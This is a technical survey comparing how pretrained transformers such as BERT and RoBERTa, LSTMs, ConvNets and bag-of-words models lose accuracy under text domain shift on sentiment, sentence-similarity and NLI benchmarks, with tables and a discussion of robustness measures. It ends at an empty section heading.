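# Pretrained Transformers, LSTMs and Bag-of-Words Models under Text Domain Shift

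## Text domain shift, the models compared and the measures of degradation

A sentiment classifier labels a text as favourable or unfavourable. Suppose a developer trains one on SST-2, a collection of pithy verdicts on films by expert reviewers, and then runs it on IMDb, where members of the public review films at full length. The task and subject are the same, but the amateurs retell the plot, digress, praise an actor while panning the film, and use words that the critics avoid. A classifier that did well on unseen sentences by critics will usually make more mistakes on the IMDb reviews.

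Domain shift is a change in the source, topic, genre or style of text between training and testing, while the task stays the same. Test text from the same source as the task's training data is in-distribution (ID), and test text from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). The word "domain" has no settled meaning in natural language processing. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, treat a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over texts X and labels Y, so a shift occurs whenever the source and target distributions differ. Under that definition, a shift can change the texts as well as the link between a text and its label. For example, the word "predictable" is usually negative in a review of a thriller but positive when it describes a car's steering.

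Robustness to domain shift is a separate problem from adversarial edits, where someone rewrites test sentences on purpose to make a model fail. It also differs from domain adaptation, where the developer has text from the target domain during training. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes this kind of robustness as a setting where that text is unavailable until the test.

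Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups trained older and newer kinds of text model on one domain and tested them on another. The newer models, transformers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, usually lost less accuracy. The tests covered sentiment, natural language inference (NLI), reading comprehension and rating how similar two sentences are. NLI means deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For sentiment and NLI, the score is accuracy. For reading comprehension, it is either exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, or F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. For sentence similarity, it is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, multiplied by 100.

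### The older models

A bag-of-words model records which words occur in a text, and a classifier learns a weight for each word. Word order is lost, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are the same input. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on a benchmark of seven datasets. They thought this crude model might hold steady under domain shift because it has high bias and low variance, meaning that it fits its training data loosely and so depends less on their peculiarities.

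A bag-of-words model cannot handle a word missing from its labelled examples. Word embeddings help by giving each word a fixed vector, with similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. If the labelled reviews contain "superb" but never "stupendous", the two vectors may be close enough for a classifier to treat the words alike. The simplest way to represent a whole text is to average its word vectors, which again discards word order.

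An LSTM (long short-term memory network) takes word order into account. It processes the text word by word and updates a memory vector at each step, with learned gates controlling how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new word enters. A ConvNet (convolutional network) applies learned filters to short windows of words. One filter might respond strongly to a negation followed by an adjective, wherever the pair appears in the text. In the comparisons, both networks take word embeddings as input, but their own weights are initialized randomly and trained only on the task's labelled examples.

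"Pretrained against not pretrained" is therefore a loose description of the contrast. Pretraining means training on large amounts of unlabelled text before using any task data, and the two standard sets of embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, are also made this way. (word2vec, for instance, learns to tell words that occur near a given word from words that do not.) GloVe was trained on far more text than BERT, roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) against roughly 3 billion, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The older models lacked pretraining for the part of the network that combines words into sentences. Their embeddings also give each word a single vector whatever the context, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan.

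### BERT, its relatives and ELMo

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), from Google, extends pretraining to the whole network, which is a transformer. Each word enters the network as a vector. At every layer, an operation called attention computes a set of weights for each word over all the words in the text, then uses the weighted sum of their vectors to build that word's next vector. After twelve or twenty-four layers, the vector for "bank" depends on whether the word "river" appears anywhere in the passage.

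In the main pretraining task, the procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trains the network to predict them from the words on both sides. It replaces 80 per cent of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with a random token, and leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask symbol never occurs in a real task. In the second task, the network predicts whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither task needs human labels. For fine-tuning, the developer then adds a small output layer and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples of one task.

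For tasks with two texts, BERT encodes both jointly as a single sequence, so attention can compare any word in one with any word in the other. The older models that Hendrycks and colleagues ran on NLI and sentence similarity encoded the two sentences separately and then compared the resulting vectors. Comparing BERT with an LSTM on those tasks therefore also compares joint with separate encoding. An LSTM does not require separate encoding, since LSTM systems with an attention layer between the two sentences existed before BERT.

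*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a pretrained language model made of LSTMs. One LSTM predicts each next word from the words before it, and another predicts each previous word from the words after it. A weighted combination of their internal states gives every word a vector that depends on its sentence. A separate task model takes these vectors as extra input while ELMo's own weights stay frozen, although in most of their tasks Peters and colleagues first continued the language-model training on text from the task's domain. ELMo is useful here because it is extensively pretrained but is not a transformer. However, comparing it with BERT does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the two also differ in their pretraining text and in the use of frozen weights.

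RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, *RoBERTa*, 2019) has the same architecture as BERT Large but was trained for longer, in bigger batches, on ten times as much text and without next-sentence prediction. The additional text came from news articles, web pages linked on Reddit and story-like web text. This made the data more varied as well as larger, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the two effects. ALBERT (Lan, Chen and colleagues, *ALBERT*, 2019) reuses one set of parameters in every layer. DistilBERT (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, 2019) has half the layers of BERT Base and was trained to reproduce the larger model's predicted probabilities as well as to fill in blanks.

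| Model | Network | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | two-layer bidirectional LSTM | 93.6 million | 1B Word Benchmark, about 30 million sentences |
| BERT Base | transformer, 12 layers | 110 million | BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words), 16GB in all |
| BERT Large | transformer, 24 layers | 340 million | as BERT Base |
| RoBERTa, large version | transformer, 24 layers | 355 million | 160GB, including all of BERT's |
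| ALBERT, four sizes | transformer, 12 or 24 layers with shared parameters | 12, 18, 60 and 235 million | as BERT Base |
| DistilBERT | transformer, 6 layers | 66 million | as BERT Base |

These figures come from the models' own papers, except ELMo's size, which comes from *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023). Sanh and colleagues list 180 million parameters for ELMo, apparently because their baseline adds two LSTMs on top of it. Parameter counts are a poor guide to computation when layers share parameters. Lan and colleagues report that the largest ALBERT has about 70 per cent of the parameters of BERT Large but processes its training data about three times more slowly.

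"In-distribution" refers throughout to the task's labelled data. Text that is OOD in this sense may still closely resemble the pretraining data. For example, RoBERTa's pretraining corpus includes 63 million English news articles, so the model has been trained on text similar to a news test set even if none of the fine-tuning examples were news.

### Four measures of degradation

S→T denotes the score of a model trained on source domain S and tested on target domain T. The studies use four quantities, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from using different ones.

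- OOD score: S→T
- Gap: (S→S) − (S→T)
- Loss on a fixed test set: (T→T) − (S→T)
- Effective robustness: (S→T) − β(S→S)

The OOD score is what a user of the model cares about, but it is a flawed measure of robustness because a model that is better at the task in general tends to score higher on every test set. The gap corrects for this by subtracting the OOD score from the in-domain score, and is what people usually mean by a "drop". The loss on a fixed test set measures how much better the same kind of model would have done on the same test text if it had been trained on that text's domain.

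*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced effective robustness for image classifiers, and *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied it to text. To compute it, the analyst scores many ordinary models on the ID and OOD test sets and fits a line through the points. The line gives β, the OOD score expected from a given ID score. A model's effective robustness is its actual OOD score minus β, so it is positive for models above the line.

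The fit uses transformed scores. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so a straight line through raw scores can hold only over part of the range. The logit transform replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit transform replaces it with Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the normal distribution function. Both stretch differences near the two ends: on the logit scale the step from 50 to 60 per cent is as long as the step from 90 to about 93. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the linear trends among image classifiers were substantially more precise after either transform. On the logit scale the line is

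logit(expected OOD) = a + b × logit(ID),

and the analyst converts the result back to a percentage before subtracting.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Model A scores 60 on its own domain and 58 on a new one, while model B scores 90 and 80. If they were trained on the new domain, A would score 63 there and B would score 82. Suppose the fitted line has a = 0 and b = 0.5. The line then halves the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. B's ID odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, an expected OOD score of 75, and A's odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 1.22 to 1, an expected score of 55.1.

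| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score | 58 | 80 | B |
| Gap | 2 | 10 | A |
| Loss on a fixed test set | 5 | 2 | B |
| Effective robustness, b = 0.5 | +2.9 | +5.0 | B |
| Effective robustness, b = 0.8 | 0.0 | −5.3 | A |

Measured by the gap, A is five times as robust as B, but nobody would choose to deploy it. A barely beats the 50 per cent that guessing gives on a two-class task, so it has little accuracy to lose. The last row uses the same scores with a steeper line, which reverses the conclusion. Effective robustness is always relative to the line, and the line depends on the models used to fit it. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that on other shifts the expected score may depend on more than ID accuracy, for example on the architecture.

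The gap has a second weakness, which concerns the test set. From the definitions it follows that

gap = loss on a fixed test set + [(S→S) − (T→T)].

The term in square brackets is the difference in difficulty between the two domains for a model trained on each, and does not measure the effect of moving between them. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, a gap of 15 points in both cases. If the model had been trained on the first of the other domains, it would have scored 80 there, so the shift lowered its score by 5 points. If it had been trained on the second, it would have scored only 70, so training elsewhere did no harm. In their own experiments, with more than 14,000 domain shifts, a large gap often came from a move to a harder domain. A move to an easier domain can hide a real loss. In the invented example,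 the bracket is −3 for A and +8 for B, because difficulty depends partly on the model. Averages are safer because, when every domain in a set serves in turn as source and as target, the differences in difficulty cancel and the average gap equals the average loss.

Separately built datasets make the problem worse, because they differ in much besides the text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, point to two reading-comprehension datasets, SQuAD and NewsQA, on which human scores differ by 10 F1 points, a difference that reflects the datasets rather than the readers' robustness. They therefore wrote new questions by SQuAD's procedure on text from other sources, and had people answer them too. They also split the gap between a model's scores on the original and new tests into three parts: an "adaptivity gap" from years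 of tuning models against one public test set, sampling error, and the effect of the change in distribution, which is the only part due to domain shift.

The loss on a fixed test set avoids most of this, but it requires labelled training data in the target domain, preferably as much as in the source domain. Many studies have only a test set for the target domain.

### Three explanations and their predictions

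The pretrained transformers may have degraded less because of their pretraining, their architecture or their higher initial accuracy. Separating the effect of initial accuracy from the other two requires a pair of models with equal ID accuracy. Such pairs are rare because the pretrained model is usually more accurate from the start. An experimenter can create one by giving the stronger model fewer labelled examples, or can use a fitted line to correct for the difference.

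If pretraining explains the transformers' robustness, then when two models have equal in-distribution accuracy, the one with more extensive pretraining should score higher out of distribution, whatever its architecture. An LSTM with language-model pretraining should beat one that has only pretrained word embeddings. A transformer and an LSTM with the same pretraining should score equally, and a transformer trained from random weights should have no advantage. More varied pretraining text might help as well as more text. BERT's pretraining corpus was much smaller than GloVe's, which suggests that volume alone does not explain robustness.

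The architectural explanation predicts the reverse pattern. If the transformer and the LSTM have equal ID accuracy and the same pretraining, the transformer should still score higher on the new domain, and pretraining the LSTM should not close the gap. On sentence-pair tasks, a fair test has to let both models encode the two sentences jointly. Otherwise, an apparent advantage of the transformer may come from comparing the sentences word by word.

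The accuracy explanation predicts that models with the same ID score will have equal OOD scores, and that every model will have an effective robustness near zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "a flawed explanation" because increases in accuracy do not directly translate into smaller gaps. They are right about the gaps, but the explanation does not predict that gaps shrink as accuracy rises. On the invented line with b = 0.5, a model at 60 per cent loses about 5 points, a model at 90 loses 15, and a model at 99 loses 8, even though ID accuracy alone determines all three OOD scores. Evidence against the explanation has to come from models with the same ID score and reliably different OOD scores.

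Pretraining can still help under the accuracy explanation. It may well be why BERT has a higher ID score, and the higher OOD score would then follow along the line. The dispute is over whether pretraining or architecture raises the OOD score beyond what the ID score predicts.

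## Sentiment and sentence similarity: BERT and RoBERTa against older models

The 2020 benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues covers thirteen models. Seven are older classifiers: a bag-of-words model, and word2vec and GloVe embeddings each combined with averaging, an LSTM or a ConvNet. Another, DocQA, is an older reading comprehension system. The remaining five are pretrained transformers: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

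For all seven datasets, the researchers trained a model on one domain, tuned its settings on held-out text from that domain, and tested it on another domain with no adaptation. They obtained the domains either by pairing separately built datasets for the same task, such as SST-2 and IMDb, or by dividing a dataset using the labels that came with it.

| Dataset | Domains | What the model predicts | Models in the published shift results |
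|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | short verdicts by film critics; full-length reviews by the public | favourable or unfavourable | seven older, three transformers |
| Yelp | reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | favourable or unfavourable | seven older, four transformers |
| Amazon | five clothing categories, plus music and films, with 50,000 reviews each | one to five stars | BERT Base only |
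| STS-B | two sources of captions (Images, MSRvid) and two of news text (Headlines, MSRpar) | how similar two sentences are | seven older, three transformers |

The remaining two datasets, MNLI and ReCoRD, test NLI and reading comprehension. The published MNLI results include no older models and the ReCoRD results include only one, DocQA, so the general finding that transformers are more robust is based mostly on film reviews, restaurant reviews and sentence similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues give one score for each model and shift, without repeated runs or error bars, so readers cannot tell how much a second training run would have changed any score.

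### Film reviews

The results for SST-2 and IMDb include the following. An arrow points from the training domain to the test domain.

| Model | SST-2→SST-2 | SST-2→IMDb | IMDb→IMDb | IMDb→SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
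| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The two right-hand columns contain the benchmark's best evidence against the explanation that ID accuracy alone determines OOD accuracy. On IMDb, the training domain, BERT Base scored 91.8, the GloVe LSTM 91.3 and both ConvNets 91.0. On SST-2, the new domain, BERT Base scored 87.6 and the other three between 79.9 and 83.0. BERT Base's lead therefore grew from 0.5 to 0.8 points on IMDb to between 4.6 and 7.7 points on SST-2.

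The most striking result in the table, the word2vec LSTM's fall from 89.9 to 63.7, deserves less weight because each model was run only once, and the 63.7 may partly reflect an unlucky run. The same network with GloVe embeddings fell only to 79.9. Among the ConvNets, however, word2vec did better than GloVe, so neither set of embeddings transferred better in general.

The results are less consistent for models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. RoBERTa had the smallest gap, at 2.8 points. The GloVe ConvNet, a small convolutional network, had a gap of 3.8 points, which makes it more robust by the usual measure than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3).

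The reason is that the two test sets differ in difficulty, by an amount that varies by model. The GloVe ConvNet scores 84.8 when trained and tested on SST-2, but 91.0 when trained and tested on IMDb. IMDb is much easier for it, which hid most of the damage when it was moved there from SST-2. For BERT Base, the two are about equally hard, at 91.9 and 91.8. Both datasets have training data, so each model's drop in score can be measured on a fixed test set by changing only the training set. The figures below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

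| Model | Loss on IMDb text | Loss on SST-2 text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 12.0 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Averaged word2vec | 8.4 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Averaged GloVe | 9.0 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 11.9 | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 9.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 10.0 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 10.0 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| BERT Base | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
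| RoBERTa | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

The transformers have a clear advantage on IMDb text. Training on SST-2 instead of IMDb lowered their scores by 1.5 to 4.6 points and the older models' scores by 8.4 to 12.0. On SST-2 text, however, bag-of-words and the word2vec ConvNet lost only 2.3 points each, about half as much as BERT Base. They had less to lose, since they scored only 80.6 and 85.3 even when trained on SST-2. Those scores are perhaps low because a critic's single sentence gives a model fewer words to learn from than a full-length IMDb review.

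On average over both directions, all three transformers lost fewer points than any of the seven older models, but the margin varied widely between older models. BERT Base lost 13.5 points less than the word2vec LSTM but only 1.6 points less than averaged GloVe vectors. A single run is not enough to establish the 1.6-point difference.

Raw scores give a developer a simpler reason to choose RoBERTa. Even when trained on a different domain from the test data, it outscored every older model trained on the test domain. RoBERTa trained on SST-2 scored 92.8 on IMDb, while the best older model trained on IMDb scored 91.3. On SST-2 the corresponding scores were 91.0 and 87.5.

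### Restaurant and product reviews

On Yelp, each model is trained on each cuisine and tested on every other, which gives twelve shifts per model. The averages below are again calculated from the published scores, with the drop taken before rounding. Because every cuisine is used for both training and testing, the drop is both the average gap and the average loss on a fixed test set.

| Model | Average ID score | Average OOD score | Drop |
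|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 85.4 | 82.9 | 2.5 |
| Averaged GloVe | 85.9 | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 88.6 | 87.8 | 0.8 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 89.0 | 87.6 | 1.3 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 89.9 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 90.2 | 89.4 | 0.7 |
| DistilBERT | 91.1 | 91.6 | −0.6 |
| BERT Base | 91.3 | 90.5 | 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 91.8 | 90.9 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the transformers as typically the most robust models on this dataset, which is true compared with bag-of-words and averaged embeddings but not with the ConvNets. The ConvNets' average drops of 0.7 and 0.9 points were about the same as those of BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was 2.9 points more accurate than the GloVe ConvNet on the cuisine it was trained on and 2.7 points more accurate on the others, so it already had its whole advantage before the shift.

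Individual Yelp comparisons are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Among models trained on American reviews, RoBERTa lost 2.2 points on Chinese restaurants and the word2vec ConvNet lost 1.0, while the GloVe LSTM gained 0.4. All but one of the 176 published Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each test set held 500 reviews. At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error of a score on 500 reviews is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between scores on two such sets is about 1.9 points, which is larger than many of the drops.

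The shift from Italian to Chinese restaurants was the hardest on average across the models. Averaged GloVe lost 8.2 points, the GloVe LSTM 6.4, the GloVe ConvNet 5.0 and RoBERTa 1.8. With the test set held fixed, RoBERTa lost nothing, scoring 92.4 on the Chinese reviews whether it was trained on Italian or Chinese ones. The GloVe LSTM still lost 6.0 points by that measure. Transformers may have a real advantage on this shift, but it disappears in the average across shifts because most changes of cuisine did little harm to any network that reads words in order.

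The Amazon data would have been a harder test, since its categories range from baby clothing to music, but the published shift results cover only BERT Base, not the older models. BERT Base kept its accuracy between closely related categories such as men's, women's and baby clothing. Its accuracy fell sharply from baby clothing to music, a shift that Hendrycks and colleagues consider closer to a domain adaptation problem.

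Lu and Jiang (2023), in *Investigating Cross-Domain Behaviors of BERT in Review Understanding*, found a similar pattern with BERT Base on three other Amazon categories: car parts, garden products and musical instruments. They trained on 2,500 reviews from one category at a time and measured the root mean squared error of the predicted star ratings. On car-part reviews, the model trained on garden products had a slightly lower error (0.624) than the model trained on car parts (0.640), while the model trained on musical instruments had a much higher one (0.860). Averaged over all the shifts, the error rose from 0.696 within a category to 0.774 across categories.

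RoBERTa's losses are also not always as small as they were on film and restaurant reviews. Calderon and colleagues fine-tuned its large version separately on six sentiment domains (reviews of five kinds of Amazon product and of airlines), with 10,000 training examples for each. Its average F1 score was 95.8 within a domain and 92.8 across domains. In the worst case, its score was 19.8 points lower when it was trained on another domain than when it was trained on the target. The loss tended to be larger when word frequencies differed more between the two domains, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 across the fine-tuned models. Tests across cuisines, where reviewers share most of their vocabulary, therefore probably understate how much performance can drop under domain shift.

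### Other comparisons with older sentiment models

No later study appears to have repeated the SST-2 and IMDb transfer with the same set of models. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) retrained ten of the models on both datasets, but their aim was to study wrong labels in the training data. Several other groups have compared BERT with older classifiers on different review data, with mixed results.

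The closest thing to an independent check was published a year before the benchmark. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained five classifiers on about 3,400 IMDb reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Two of the five, a support vector machine (SVM) and Naive Bayes, are simple classifiers that take bag-of-words input. The third, a Bi-LSTM, reads the text in both directions and started from random word vectors, so it had no pretraining. The fourth was an LSTM that took ELMo's pretrained vectors as input.

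| Model | IMDb (ID) | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 77.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 82.4 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| BERT Base | 90.2 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

BERT had the highest accuracy on all three new domains, but it lost the least accuracy only on Twitter, where it fell 10.9 points and the Bi-LSTM fell 25.1. On Amazon it lost 10.2 points, about as much as the SVM, and on Yelp it lost 4.9, more than the SVM or either LSTM. Kaushik and colleagues did not train on the target domains, so the loss on a fixed test set can't be calculated from their results.

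ELMo is more informative than BERT here because its ID accuracy was ordinary. It matched Naive Bayes on IMDb at 82.4 but beat it by 12.2 points on Amazon, 4.9 on Twitter and 4.5 on Yelp. It scored below the SVM on IMDb but above it on all three new domains, although by only 0.2 on Yelp. Higher ID accuracy cannot explain these results, and the transformer architecture cannot either, since ELMo is made of LSTMs. Pretraining is therefore the most likely cause, although the original IMDb test set had only 488 reviews, so the match in ID accuracy is approximate.

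Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the verdict was reversed and everything else stayed the same, mainly to find out what classifiers had learned from such reviews. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had given strong positive weight to "romantic" and strong negative weight to "horror", which indicate a film's genre. The workers had no reason to change these words, so the words no longer predicted the label in a training set with both versions of each review.

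Replacing half of the original training reviews with rewritten ones greatly improved most of the older models. On Amazon, the Bi-LSTM rose from 65.9 to 82.7, Naive Bayes from 66.9 to 82.6 and BERT from 80.0 to 85.1. On Yelp, Naive Bayes reached 89.6 and BERT 89.4. Much of the older models' disadvantage on those two domains therefore came from accidental associations in the labelled data. BERT appears to have relied on them less. When trained only on original reviews, it classified 86.1 per cent of the rewritten ones correctly, against 54.3 per cent for the SVM. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT may have benefited from seeing a larger body of text in which those associations did not hold. The associations do not fully explain BERT's advantage, since on Twitter it still led the best of the other models by 9 points when the rewritten reviews were included in training.

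Results in Polish are less favourable to BERT. Kocoń, Miłkowski and Zaśko-Zielińska (2019), in *Multi-Level Sentiment Analysis of PolEmo 2.0*, collected reviews of hotels, doctors, products and university teachers. They trained each classifier either on the test domain or on the other three, so the loss can be measured on a fixed test set. The largest test sets contain about 2,500 single sentences on hotels and 2,300 on medicine. On hotel sentences, training on the other domains lowered F1 by 12.0 points for BERT, 11.8 for a bidirectional LSTM and 13.7 for a logistic regression on word embeddings. On medical sentences, the losses were 13.8, 12.5 and 15.9. BERT was slightly more accurate than the LSTM on both domains, whichever training data was used, but it was no more robust to the shift.

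On whole reviews, BERT lost the least of the three on hotels (4.8 points) and the most on medicine (11.0). The product and school test sets contain only about 50 reviews each, too few to distinguish the models. BERT's weaker results may be partly due to the language of its pretraining. The older models used embeddings from a large Polish corpus, and Kocoń and colleagues had not yet trained a BERT on that corpus.

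*Cross-domain Sentiment Classification in Spanish* (Estienne, Vera and Rey Vega, 2023) compares a BERT pretrained on Spanish with a bidirectional LSTM that had no pretraining. The researchers trained both on up to 439,250 product reviews and tested them on other product reviews, film reviews and tweets, with five levels of sentiment. Both models transferred very poorly to film reviews and tweets. BERT did better when trained on only a fraction of the labelled reviews, but with all of them the two models scored about the same. A very large labelled dataset may thus substitute for some of what pretraining provides. BERT's advantage may also have been limited because its pretraining text included Wikipedia, subtitles and news but nothing resembling a review.

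*Baszta* (2026) reports a similar result outside sentiment. It describes a Polish classifier of the same name, which flags several kinds of unsafe text, and compares a pretrained Polish BERT with logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences. The BERT led by 4.3 points on validation data (91.1 against 86.8) and by 3.4 on an outside test set (49.6 against 46.2), where both models scored about 40 points lower.

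### Sentence similarity

The largest differences in the 2020 benchmark come from STS-B. Some of the results Hendrycks and colleagues published are:

| Model | Images→Images | Images→MSRvid | Headlines→Headlines | Headlines→MSRpar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 39.7 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| Averaged GloVe | 61.2 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 25.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 75.7 | 38.3 | 66.2 | −1.9 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 81.8 | 62.0 | 67.4 | 9.8 |
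| BERT Base | 91.8 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 69.9 |
| BERT Large | 92.8 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 75.5 |

To summarize their findings, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the LSTM falling from 75.7 to 38.3 while RoBERTa moved from 94.2 to 94.3. These shifts look mild, since Images and MSRvid are both collections of captions, and Headlines and MSRpar both come from news. Yet the word2vec LSTM trained on Headlines had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings on MSRpar, so its predictions there were useless.

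Differences in difficulty do not account for this. An LSTM trained and tested on MSRvid scored 85.9, and training on Images instead lowered the score by 47.6 points. The same change lowered BERT Base's score by 2.9 points and RoBERTa's by 0.6. The transformers lost more points on news. When tested on MSRpar after training on Headlines instead of MSRpar, BERT Base lost 8.9 points, RoBERTa 11.3, BERT Large 18.0 and the word2vec LSTM 48.6.

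The trouble with the comparison is that BERT and RoBERTa encoded each pair jointly, while the older models encoded the two sentences separately. An older model's prediction was the cosine of the angle between its two sentence vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A model that reads the captions "a man is slicing an onion" and "a man is slicing a potato" together can match the words they share and isolate the one pair that differs. From such examples it learns that the same action with a different object means moderate similarity, which could apply just as well to captions about dogs or guitars. A model that encodes the sentences separately has to compress each one into a vector, and the angle between any two vectors must reflect how similar the sentences are. If it has fitted those vectors to one collection of captions, there is no reason to expect the angles to be right for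 another. Reading the sentences together could therefore produce much of the robustness by itself.

The simplest models give some support to this suspicion. The bag-of-words model scored 60.7 on MSRvid after training there but 4.4 after training on Images, and averaged GloVe scored 66.8 and 6.1. An untrained cosine between word counts or averaged GloVe vectors would give the same score on MSRvid whatever the training domain, so both models must have learned some transformation of their inputs that suited one source and failed on the other. The untrained cosine might well have scored higher than 4.4, and including it would have shown how much of the collapse came from the training procedure.

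Sentiment classification does not have this problem, because each input is a single text. The film reviews are therefore better evidence for a transformer advantage than the sentence pairs, even though the differences between models are much smaller. The benchmark includes neither BERT with the two sentences encoded separately nor an LSTM with attention between them, so its results cannot be used to determine how much of the STS-B result is due to joint reading.

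## Natural language inference across genres and datasets

NLI is a sentence-pair task like STS-B, so the same concern about joint encoding applies. The evidence is better for NLI because several older models compare the two sentences word by word. The most widely used of these, ESIM, encodes each sentence with a bidirectional LSTM and then applies attention between the two.

The first sentence of an NLI pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), were built using almost the same procedure. A crowd worker receives a premise and writes three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is, one that might be true, and one that must be false. SNLI has about 570,000 pairs, and all its premises are image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017)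 introduced MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres of American English.

### Genres within MultiNLI

MultiNLI's training set includes only five of the genres: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The "matched" test pairs come from these five, while the "mismatched" pairs come from the others: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, academic-press non-fiction and short posts on linguistics.

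Hendrycks and colleagues used three of the ten genres. They trained four transformers on telephone conversations and published these accuracies:

| Model | Telephone (ID) | Letters | Face-to-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| BERT Base | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| BERT Large | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.4 |

They conclude that pretrained transformers can withstand various kinds of shift. But without an older model in the table, we cannot tell whether the transformers were robust or the shift was easy. The baselines that Williams and colleagues published with the dataset resolve this question. Their simplest model adds up the word embeddings of each sentence. All three models below were trained on the five matched genres.

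| Model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Summed embeddings | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| ESIM | 72.3 | 72.1 |

None of them lost more than 0.3 points, so the transformers had almost no loss to reduce. Williams and colleagues also tested the benchmark's own shift. They trained the summed-embedding model on telephone conversations alone, and it scored 63 per cent on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point higher than on telephone conversations. BERT Base lost a little under a point on the same shift. BERT's small gain on letters is probably due to an easier test set, since ESIM also trained on telephone conversations but not on letters, and it scored 74.7 on letters and 72.2 on telephone conversations.

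Genre did not matter more once models could fit the training genres better, although Williams and colleagues had expected it to. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on SNLI and MultiNLI together, ten times each. ESIM averaged 77.4 on matched genres and 77.0 on mismatched ones, BERT Base 84.7 and 84.9, and RoBERTa Large 90.0 on both. This may be partly because only the premises change genre. The same pool of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, from similar instructions.

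### Between SNLI and MultiNLI

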